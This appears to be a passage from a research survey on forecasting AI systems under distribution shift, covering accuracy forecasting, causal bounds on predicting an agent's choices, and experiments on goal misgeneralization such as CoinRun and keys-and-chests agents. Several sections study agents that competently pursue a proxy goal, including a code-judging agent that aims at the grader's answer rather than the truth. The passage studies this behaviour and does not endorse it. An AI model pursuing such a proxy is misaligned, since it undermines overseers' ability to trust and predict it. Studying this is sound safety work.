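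Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies drew their plots. WhyShift has a separate line for each pair of conditions, whereas Gardner and colleagues calculated one correlation over all the tasks together. If every model scores about 95% before the shift and 90% after it on an easy task, and about 65% and 60% on a hard one, the points from both tasks together form a clear upward line, even when the order of the models on each task is random. Such a line can show that easy tasks tend to stay easy, but it doesn't help much in choosing a model for a particular hospital.

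Gardner and colleagues also kept only the best configuration of each type of model, while WhyShift included weak ones. This difference is less likely to explain the poor fits in WhyShift, because weak configurations tend to do badly on every distribution, so including them would usually make a linear trend clearer.

In TableShift, the drop in accuracy correlated at about 0.7 with label shift, a change in how common each right answer is. Accuracy on the old data and label shift together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drop and concept shift, and tentatively suggest that covariate shift accounts for most of the rest.

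But label shift and concept shift often occur together. In the census data, 41% of Californians earn at least $50,000, compared with 11% of Puerto Ricans. Part of that gap is concept shift, because it exists between people with the same recorded details. To use the 99% result, a forecaster would also have to know how common each answer is in the new conditions. Published statistics sometimes provide this, but the unlabeled inputs alone don't.

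Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounders, unrecorded causes that affect both the inputs and the right answer, are a common source of the different kinds of shift. A state's economic policies, for example, may influence both household incomes and who receives food stamps. If two states have different policies, the inputs, the share of households with food stamps and the right answer for a given household can all differ at once.

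In one simulation, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but the confounder's average differs between environments. A model trained on all the environments together therefore learns that the outcome falls as the input rises. It learns the correct direction when it also receives summary statistics of each environment, such as the average input.

Extra columns can contain traces of the confounder, which may be why they help even when they aren't causes of the outcome. On real datasets from TableShift, XGBoost averaged 77.0% in new conditions when it used every column and 69.9% when it used only the causes.

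Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure how much concept shift eight of the TableShift datasets contain. They got about 2 bits of information for seven of them. A yes-or-no answer can contain at most 1 bit, so these values can't be the actual amounts of shift, and how much concept shift TableShift contains remains unclear. WhyShift is therefore the better guide for someone comparing models for one new place, because its lines bear directly on that comparison.

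### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the matter

Two imaginary worlds show why new inputs without right answers may not be enough for a forecast:

- World 1: the new inputs arrive, every right answer follows the old pattern, and the model's accuracy is a.
- World 2: the same inputs arrive, every yes-or-no answer is the opposite of the one in world 1, and the model's accuracy is 1 − a.

The old data, the model and the unlabeled new inputs are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must give the same forecast in both. If a is 90%, the forecast will be wrong by at least 40 points in one of the worlds.

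*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers a forecaster who knows the old distribution completely and how often each new input occurs. It proves that this forecaster can determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if further assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y | X) in the new conditions. Forecasting the accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible predictor. Every label-free method therefore depends on some assumption about the shift, including the paper's own method, Average Thresholded Confidence.

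A complete reversal of the answers is unlikely in practice, but the problem also arises with ordinary shifts. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a certain illness, and 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have a cough. A model that answers "ill" for every patient with a cough and "healthy" for everyone else is right 80% of the time. At a second clinic, where nobody has diagnosed the patients yet, only 36% have a cough.

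One possibility is that a cough means the same thing at both clinics. In the first clinic, 75% of patients with a cough were ill and 87.5% of those without one were healthy. The model's accuracy at the second clinic should then be:

0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%

The other possibility is that the illness is rarer, but makes people cough as often as before. For 36% of patients to cough, 10% of them must be ill. The accuracy should then be:

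0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 70% = 72%

So the same unlabeled data support forecasts that accuracy will rise and that it will fall. Garg and colleagues show that this conflict between covariate shift and label shift is general. A doctor who knew that an outbreak had just ended might be able to resolve it, since that would make the second account more likely. If that account is true, only 25% of the second clinic's coughing patients are ill, so concept shift has occurred too.

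A detector that looks for changes in the inputs will miss a new eligibility rule if the same households keep applying, and it can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes four datasets where every standard detector easily distinguished old inputs from new ones, although the model's accuracy hardly fell. Most of the change was among inputs that the model already classified correctly.

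### What a small labeled sample buys

A forecaster who has the right answers for a random sample of cases from the new conditions can estimate the new accuracy directly, without assuming anything about the kind of shift. The California income model scored about 72% in Puerto Rico. At that accuracy, the estimate would have a standard error of 4.5 points with 100 labeled cases and 2.8 points with 250. A drop of 10 points would probably show up with 100 cases and almost certainly with 250.

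In the Puerto Rican data, 89% of people earn less than $50,000. Even a sample of 50 cases would have revealed this high share, with about 45 people below the threshold, whereas no test in California could. A rule that always answers "less than $50,000" would beat the California model by about 17 points in Puerto Rico, although it would be useless for finding high earners. In California the same rule would be right only 59% of the time.

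Labeled cases are also useful for choosing between models. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of using California data to pick a configuration, and all three gave similar results in Puerto Rico. Picking the configuration that did best on a set of Puerto Rican cases improved both the tree-based methods and those designed to withstand shifts.

They then added 250 Puerto Rican cases to the 20,000 from California and retrained. This helped more when all 250 came from the group in which the two places differed most, mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. But they used 4,000 labeled Puerto Rican cases to find that group, so the improvement required more than 250 labels.

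The affected jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues suspected that language was the cause and added each person's English proficiency from the census. The drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico then shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding English proficiency made no significant difference in South Dakota, where the California model had lost almost as much accuracy, so anyone using the model there would have needed a separate labeled sample.

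## What choices in one environment can prove about choices in another

A few hundred labeled cases can show how accurate a system is in a new environment, but only after someone has run it there. People often want to know what an agent will do before they let it act there. Bellot and colleagues work out how much an agent's record can prove about its choices in a new environment, assuming the agent is competent and consistent.

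### Three premises

Their running example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients with a certain disease. Doctors have watched it treat ordinary patients. They now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which keeps blood pressure high, and need to predict which treatment it will choose for them.

The paper describes both the world and the AI's picture of the world with structural causal models. In such a model, each variable has a rule that computes its value from other variables and hidden factors. In the example, one rule uses hidden factors such as general fitness to set a patient's blood pressure. Another uses the treatment, the blood pressure and the same hidden factors to determine whether the patient recovers. An intervention replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged. The second drug is an intervention that replaces the blood pressure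 rule with "high for everyone".

The theorems rest on three premises:

- The AI behaves as if it had a world model of this kind.
- It chooses the act with the highest expected utility according to that model. In the example, utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and the observer can see it.
- It is grounded, which means that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of each act in the environment where people observed it.

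A "belief" here is just a probability computed from the model, so the premises make no claim about how the AI works inside.

Grounding lets an observer use statistics from the old environment in place of the AI's beliefs about it. The theorems therefore depend on the results of each treatment as well as on which one the AI preferred. An AI that always gave treatment 1 would leave no results for treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues assume the record contains some cases of every combination, perhaps because the AI explored before it settled on a policy.

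### A known intervention

The first two rows of this table give the record for every ten patients. The last two rows show what two world models predict would happen to the same six patients if a drug raised their blood pressure.

| Patients | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|
| Four with high blood pressure | 2 | 4 |
| Six with low blood pressure | 2 | 2 |
| The same six with raised pressure, first model | 0 | 4 |
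| The same six with raised pressure, second model | 6 | 0 |

Both models fit the record exactly. If everyone takes the second drug, the first model predicts that treatment 1 will work for eight patients in ten and treatment 0 for two, so an AI with that model would choose treatment 1. The second model predicts that treatment 1 will work for four and treatment 0 for eight, so an AI with that model would choose treatment 0. The doctors can't tell which model the AI has, because the record doesn't show how the six patients would do with high blood pressure.

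The preference gap is the expected utility of one act minus that of another, according to the AI's model of the new conditions. The gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.6 in the first model and −0.4 in the second. An observer can rule out an act if some other act has higher expected utility in every model that fits the record. The AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one act, and strongly predictable if only one act is left. The two are equivalent when there are only two treatments.

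Theorem 1 gives the lowest preference gap that the record allows when the intervention is known. The worst case for treatment 1 is that it would work for none of the six patients and treatment 0 would work for all of them. Let z stand for high blood pressure, and let P₁ and P₀ be the probabilities under each treatment. Then:

lowest gap = P₁(z, Y=1) + P₀(z, Y=0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

The result is negative, so the doctors can't rule out treatment 0. The same calculation for treatment 0 over treatment 1 gives −0.8, so they can't rule out treatment 1 either. The record does narrow the possibilities a little, since both figures would be −1 without it.

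If the treatments themselves don't affect blood pressure, there is a simpler way to write the formula. Let q be the share of patients in the record with high blood pressure, and g the difference between the two treatments' success rates among them:

lowest gap = q × g − (1 − q)

The first term is the advantage visible in the record, and the second is the share of patients whose response to high blood pressure nobody has seen. The table shows what happens as q changes if treatment 1 always works for patients with high blood pressure and treatment 0 works half the time.

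| Share of the record with high blood pressure | Lowest gap | Can the doctors rule out treatment 0? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | No |
| 40% | −0.4 | No |
| 60% | −0.1 | No |
| 70% | 0.05 | Yes |
| 95% | 0.425 | Yes |

In general, the share of the record that comes from patients with high blood pressure, q, must be greater than 1/(1 + g), where g is treatment 1's success rate minus treatment 0's. Even if treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 never did, q would have to be more than half. If treatment 1 were only 10 percentage points better, q would have to be more than about 91%.

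This requirement is much stronger than the one for reweighting, which assumes that each group keeps the same sort of cases. An intervention puts new patients into the high-pressure group, and they may respond differently from those who were already in it. The new conditions must have been common in the old data, not just within its support.

Theorem 1 holds in both directions. If the lowest gap is zero or below for every alternative to an act, some world model fits the record and doesn't make that act inferior. No analysis of the same data could therefore rule the act out without further assumptions.

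The full theorem also covers predictions for patients with a particular feature c, such as dizziness. Let A₁ and A₀ be the two treatments' success rates among dizzy patients with high blood pressure. The lowest gap is then:

A₁P₁(c, z) / (P₁(c, z) + 1 − P₁(z)) − (A₀P₀(c, z) + 1 − P₀(z)) / (P₀(c, z) + 1 − P₀(z))

In the favorable case, 95% of patients have high blood pressure. If 2% of those are dizzy, the lowest gap for dizzy patients is about −0.59, compared with 0.425 for patients in general. This is because the AI may believe that raising the blood pressure of the other 5% would make them all dizzy, and they would then make up most of the dizzy group. A forecast about the average patient can therefore be certain even when a forecast about an unusual patient is very uncertain.

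### Records from several environments

Theorem 2 covers an AI that is grounded in several environments. Suppose a new clinic sets both blood pressure and diet, so every patient has high blood pressure and eats little salt. In the ordinary record, 36% of patients fit this description. In an earlier trial, doctors raised everyone's blood pressure, and 90% of the patients happened to eat little salt. Suppose also that treatment 1 always works for such patients and treatment 0 works half the time. Based on the ordinary record, the success rate of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 in the new clinic could be as low as −0.46. The trial raises this lower bound to 0.35, which rules out treatment 0.

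The theorem also lets an observer combine environments, by using one environment to find the least that treatment 1 could achieve and another to find the most that treatment 0 could achieve. Adding an environment never makes the result less informative. But in each environment, somebody must have set some of the variables that will be set under the new conditions. Ten more clinics with the same mix of patients would only enlarge the sample.

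Research on inverse reinforcement learning has found a similar benefit from variety. The observer knows how the environment works and tries to infer the agent's reward, the quantity the agent tries to maximize. Behavior in one environment usually reveals only part of the reward. For example, if a robot can't get through a locked door, its behavior doesn't show how much it values what is on the other side. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which agents with the same reward, acting in two sufficiently different environments, reveal that reward up to an added constant. The observer can then compute the best policy for any other environment with the same reward. Since real data are finite, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires only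 that the recovered reward transfer to within a margin of error.

It also matters which environments the observer picks. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the observer first watches the agent in each available environment, then repeatedly chooses the environment that would add most to what the observer knows about the reward. In the paper's experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Within the available environments, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. In other environments, some error may remain however much data the observer collects. The guarantees assume that the agent pursues the same reward everywhere and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already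 knows.

### When nobody says what changed

In the cases so far, the AI knows exactly what the intervention does. In Theorem 3, it knows only that some variable, such as blood pressure, now follows a different rule. The lowest gap is then −1 for every pair of acts, so the observer can't rule out any act, whatever the record contains.

Suppose the AI takes the change to mean that every patient's blood pressure has flipped, from high to low or from low to high. The record shows each patient at only one blood pressure, so it is consistent with a model in which treatment 1 fails for every flipped patient and treatment 0 works for all of them. It is equally consistent with a model in which treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 fails.

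An AI that doesn't notice the change is easier to predict because it makes the same choice for each input as before, just as Llama-2 kept naming Wolf as Pennsylvania's governor after he left office. So a vague warning that "things are different here" can make a competent agent less predictable than no warning would.

Theorem 4 shows how much it helps to give the AI data on the inputs in the new setting. Suppose the record comes from young patients, 40% of whom have high blood pressure, and the new patients are older. The AI learns that 90% of them have high blood pressure, but not why. For a new patient with high blood pressure, the lowest gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least:

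1 − (2 − P₁(z, Y=1) − P₀(z, Y=0)) / 0.9 = 1 − 1.4 / 0.9 ≈ −0.55

The theorem gives −1 in the other direction. (These figures follow from the formula in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text has a sign reversed.) The doctors can't rule out treatment 0, even though treatment 1 worked for every young patient with high blood pressure, because many of the older patients may have high blood pressure for a different reason, and the AI may believe that treatment 1 would fail for them.

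Theorem 4's limits are not always the tightest possible, so it can fail to rule out an act that could be ruled out. For the second gap, it gives −1, while counting patients directly gives −0.89. The theorem can still rule out an act when the record is good. For example, if 95% of the young patients had high blood pressure, with the same success rates as before, the lowest gap for the older ones would be 0.36, which rules out treatment 0.

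### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Two further theorems are about whether a record of an AI's choices can reveal what it believes about the fairness and harm of its own acts. Fairness and harm both depend on what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances, which nobody can observe.

The fairness question is whether a person would have done better or worse as a member of another group. Theorem 5 shows that the difference can lie anywhere in a range one unit wide. If a treatment works for 60% of one group, the AI may believe that the same people would have had any success rate from 0 to 100% in the other group, a difference of between −60 and +40 percentage points. The range always includes zero, so a record can never prove that an AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are nearly fair.

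Theorem 6 concerns harm, the chance that a patient fails to recover with the chosen treatment but would have recovered with another. The paper's formula instead bounds the chance that both treatments would work. Under the paper's definition, if the chosen treatment works for a share s₁ of patients and the alternative for s₀, the harm lies between max(0, s₀ − s₁) and min(s₀, 1 − s₁). In the medical example, where treatment 1 works for 60% of ordinary patients and treatment 0 for 40%, the AI may believe that choosing treatment 1 harms between 0% and 40% of them.

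### Are real agents like this?

Some theoretical work supports the premise that capable agents have world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of subgoals. It proves that an observer can recover the probability of each outcome in the environment from such an agent's choices.

The method resembles finding a person's odds by offering them bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability p. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals, "the door opens at most k times in n tries" and "the door opens more than k times". A competent agent usually goes for whichever is more likely. By raising k until the agent switches, the observer learns roughly what p is. If the agent's success rate is within a fraction δ of the best possible for goals with up to n subgoals, the error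 in p is at most:

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 with 51 subgoals and 0.05 with 201. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or can't fully observe their environment, although random choices make the recovered model less accurate.

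The theorem gives the medical example limited support, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next act need not have learned these probabilities. The medical AI makes one choice per patient, and it could treat ordinary patients as well as possible by following the rule "always give treatment 1", without knowing how often either treatment works. Adapting to a new environment also takes more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. An agent may know which combinations of blood pressure and health tend to follow each act without knowing which of the two affects the other, and that matters when the second drug is used.

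Grounding doesn't have to be exact. Bellot and colleagues let the AI's probability for any event differ from the true one by up to 0.1 (the total variation distance). The two lowest gaps then fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. They estimated the new figures by sampling distributions close to the true one, which can miss the worst case. Shifting 0.1 of probability in the least favorable direction under each treatment gives −0.6 and −0.9. In the favorable case, with 95% of patients in the high-pressure group, the gap falls from 0.425 to 0.225, so the doctors could still rule out treatment 0.

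They relax the second premise in a similar way. A boundedly rational AI may fail to notice small differences in utility, so an observer should rule out an act only if the lowest gap is above some threshold λ. If the AI reliably notices differences of 5 points or more, λ is 0.05, and the lowest gap in the favorable case is well above it. But λ is hard to find, because an AI that chooses carefully in familiar conditions may be less careful in strange ones.

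Some departures from the premises are harder to account for with a margin of error. Richens and colleagues note that current agents don't satisfy the strict axioms of rational choice. An AI trained never to do certain things, whatever their expected utility, would also break the second premise. The causal models have no loops, so the results may be unreliable where an act changes the conditions that lead to the next act.

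### When the goal itself is uncertain

The premises also require the observer to know the AI's utility. Suppose the AI has learned a proxy, its own notion of a healthy patient, that produced good results in training. Without any assumption about how the proxy relates to actual recovery, the lowest gap is −1 and the record is useless.

Bellot and colleagues assume that, whenever a patient in the record recovers, the proxy also counts the patient as healthy with a probability of at least α. The lowest gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then at least:

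α × P₁(z, Y=1) − 1

With α = 0.9, this gives −0.64, and −0.82 in the other direction. They describe these results as only slightly lower than before, but the formula can never give a positive number, even if α is 1 and every patient has high blood pressure. This kind of assumption can't rule out any act because it covers only the patients who recover, so the AI might still count all of treatment 0's failures as successes.

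A second assumption solves this. If the proxy also counts at least a share α of the patients who don't recover as unhealthy, the lowest gap becomes:

α × (P₁(z, Y=1) + P₀(z, Y=0)) − 1

In the favorable case, with α = 0.9, this is 0.28, which rules out treatment 0. So prediction is still possible with a proxy, as long as the proxy agrees with the intended goal about both successes and failures in the kind of situation the new conditions will produce.

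In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both goals under every training distribution. Behavior in such an environment can't reveal which of the two goals an agent has.

In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, an agent that aims to give the true answer will behave the same there as one that aims to give the engineer's answer. They differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, which the first agent will call incorrect and the second will call correct. A forecaster could not tell the two agents apart even with a million more examples that the engineer can judge correctly.

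Friedl and colleagues prove that if the environment is ambiguous in this way, and a training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, the method may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. This holds even if all the training feedback was correct. If the engineer instead makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training will repeat those mistakes, which makes its behavior easier to forecast.

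The weak point in the argument for ambiguous environments is its assumption that training doesn't favor any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training methods could favor one goal over another. Experiments on proxy goals can test for such a tendency, which wouldn't show in the agent's behavior in the ambiguous environment because both goals lead to the same behavior there.

### What causal knowledge adds

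An observer can often predict more by assuming something about how the variables affect each other. In the medical example, the uncertainty comes from hidden factors that may influence both blood pressure and recovery. Without such factors, patients whose blood pressure was raised would respond like those whose blood pressure was already high. Treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The preference gap would be exactly 0.5, and the doctors could rule out treatment 0 even though only 40% of the patients in the record had high blood pressure.

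Bellot and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that hidden factors don't distort the relation between blood pressure and recovery among patients who are alike in some recorded feature. This gives a range instead of a single figure, but the range is narrower than the one the record gives by itself. The assumption also has to hold in the AI's model. If the doctors know there are no hidden factors but the AI's model includes some, its choice may still surprise them.

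Knowing which mechanisms can change helps with classifiers too. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, draw this knowledge as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and a mark on each variable whose rule may differ in the new place. From the diagram and the old data they compute the worst error rate a classifier could have there. One of their examples compares three classifiers in two familiar places and a new one:

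| What the classifier uses | First place | Second place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the outcome and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Only causes of the outcome | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An effect of the outcome with a stable rule | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first and third classifiers look about equally safe in the two familiar environments, and someone extrapolating from their error rates would probably choose the first. The diagram shows that the first depends on a feature whose rule may change, while the third depends on one whose rule will not. The third also does much better than the classifier that uses only causes.

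## Situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy

Friedl and colleagues' two code-judging agents give the same answers on all the code that the engineer can judge correctly, so nobody can tell from those answers which agent a training method has produced. Researchers have studied this kind of ambiguity by training small game-playing agents in environments where two goals earn the same reward, then moving them to environments where the goals require different actions and watching what they do.

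### Skilled at the wrong task

An agent may do badly in new conditions because its skills fail, like a robot that gets stuck against a wall. Or it may keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, which is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this second kind of failure.

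Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write the definition compactly. Let R be the intended reward, R′ a proxy reward, π the agent's policy and π(R) the best policy for R. Then:

in training: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

in the new conditions: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) is very different from π(R)

To apply the definition, an observer has to distinguish a wrong goal from broken skills. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through a grid: either the agent was heading for a particular square, with a few random moves, or it followed a fixed rule that chose each move based on what was in front of it. The first explanation had a probability of 99.99% for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 6.7% for an agent that had memorized a route and got lost when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger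 environments, so researchers usually judge by watching the agent.

A forecaster who has identified the proxy can often predict such an agent's behavior well, even when its reward collapses.

### CoinRun, and keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues' agents were small networks trained from scratch on simple video games, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

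The agent still picked up many coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment while presenting a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, and found that an ordinarily trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might have mistaken it for a clumsy coin-seeker.

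This behavior fits the proxy "go to the wall" as well as "go right". To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it did so all 114 times it got there. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, so anyone using them to forecast the agent's behavior would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

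In the keys-and-chests game, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

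A few exceptions in training can prevent this kind of failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent also learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. An agent trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues started with the cheese in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the area where it could be, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

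### Defining the shift

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal definition of a proxy-distinguishing shift. It divides a game's levels into two types, based on the return, which is the total reward with later rewards counting slightly less:

- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
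- A level is **C-distinguishing** if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the highest possible return on the intended goal.

In a proxy-distinguishing shift, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the distribution in use. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The most worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

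Suppose returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. After the shift, it can lose more than βC. If α is 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.5, the policy falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average return in training but can lose more than 0.5 after the shift. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so a shortfall of 0.01 may go unnoticed. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will produce it.

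A forecaster who knows which levels are distinguishing can reweight the old results, as with any other change in the mix of groups, unless α is zero, because then the record contains no distinguishing levels.

### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined how large α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, has to be to prevent goal misgeneralization in three maze games. They trained agents with α between 0.001% and 10%, and with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested them on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. The last column gives the α at which ordinary training, which draws each batch of levels at random from a fixed mix, stopped producing goal misgeneralization.

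| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Ten percent is a large share of training levels. In the corner game, the agent still misgeneralized when 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, although 200 million steps of training would have included about 15,000 such levels. Its skills were intact, since it did well on ordinary levels and reached the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

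These shares depend on the details of the game, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun can't be used to predict how many exceptions another task will need. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had made the proxy easier to learn by encoding the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once. When they encoded both once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Longer training also helped at a share of 0.1%, where the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing after more than 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps brought little improvement.

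Other training methods choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal, so these methods train it more on those levels. In theory, a policy that nearly minimizes the worst regret over all levels is also nearly optimal after any shift among the levels.

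In the corner game, every regret-based method in the study worked when 1% of training levels were distinguishing ones. The most advanced method, which also edited levels to make similar ones and had access to the exact best return for each level, worked at every share above zero, even 0.001%. When it had to estimate the best return instead, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. With no distinguishing levels (α = 0), it worked only when its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

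### Color, shape or something else

The researchers built the corner and dish proxies into the games, but agents can also pick up features that nobody thought of. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that color influenced its choice more than shape did.

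Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the explanation was more complicated, because shrinking the picture to the size the agent received made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They fixed this in a simpler maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of random events in training.

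Most of these agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line, as if shape now mattered more. The agents received each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line in the green channel could find a green line the same way. A test without background textures supports this explanation. In that test, the strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the variation remains unexplained, and some agents may have learned to look for the shape itself.

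### Testing many agents on many choices

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) gave 12 possible goals.

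They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals, then trained copies of each agent further, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents for the first analysis. They used another 190 agents to extend the study to training with a worthless second object in the maze, for a total of 298.

Each test maze contained two objects, drawn from a set of 24 that included a new goal color (green) and two new shapes. This gave 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. The first 108 agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so their training had not taught them how to choose between two.

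Their choices could have been erratic, but they were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as in chess rankings, so that the chance of an agent choosing object A over object B is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of being preferred. Scores fitted separately for each agent on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favorite in the rest 89.73% of the time, excluding pairs where the agent had hardly any preference.

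This is good evidence that a sample of choices from the new kind of situation can predict other choices of that kind. It is weaker evidence about objects the agent was never tested on, because the objects in the held-out pairs also appeared in pairs that Brown and Young used to fit the scores. The sample was also large, at about 20,700 runs per agent.

The scores show that, on average, the agents had learned to pursue shape more than color. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. But not every agent favored shape. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things.

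Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. When two successive goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained to reach a red object and then a red cross valued red more, but crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

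### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, assumes that a few hidden numbers determine what an agent pursues, and simulates how training changes those numbers.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each color and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 everywhere else.
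2. Give the simulated agent a list w of ten hidden numbers, all starting at the same value w₀. The value of an object to the agent is v = φ · Sw. S is a table of numbers that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
3. Convert values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the chance of reaching a first is exp(vₐ) / (exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
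4. Simulate the first stage of training by adjusting w in 100 steps to increase P + τh(P). P is the chance of reaching the goal, and h(P) measures how uncertain that outcome is. The number τ controls the weight of h(P), which stops the goal's value from growing without limit.
5. If there is a second stage, continue from the resulting w with the new goal.
6. Predict the agent's choices from the final w.
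7. Compare the predictions with real agents' choices, adjust S, τ and w₀ to reduce the errors, and repeat.

S, τ and w₀ contain 57 adjustable numbers in total, and all the agents share them. The real networks have 4.8 million parameters each.

When there is only one object in the maze, a stage of training ends once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The hidden numbers then change from w to:

w + (1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² × Sᵀφ

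Here v is the goal's value before that stage. In the fitted model, τ is 0.698, so training raises the value of every goal to 1.43. At that value, the chance of reaching a goal is 81% when the maze contains nothing else.

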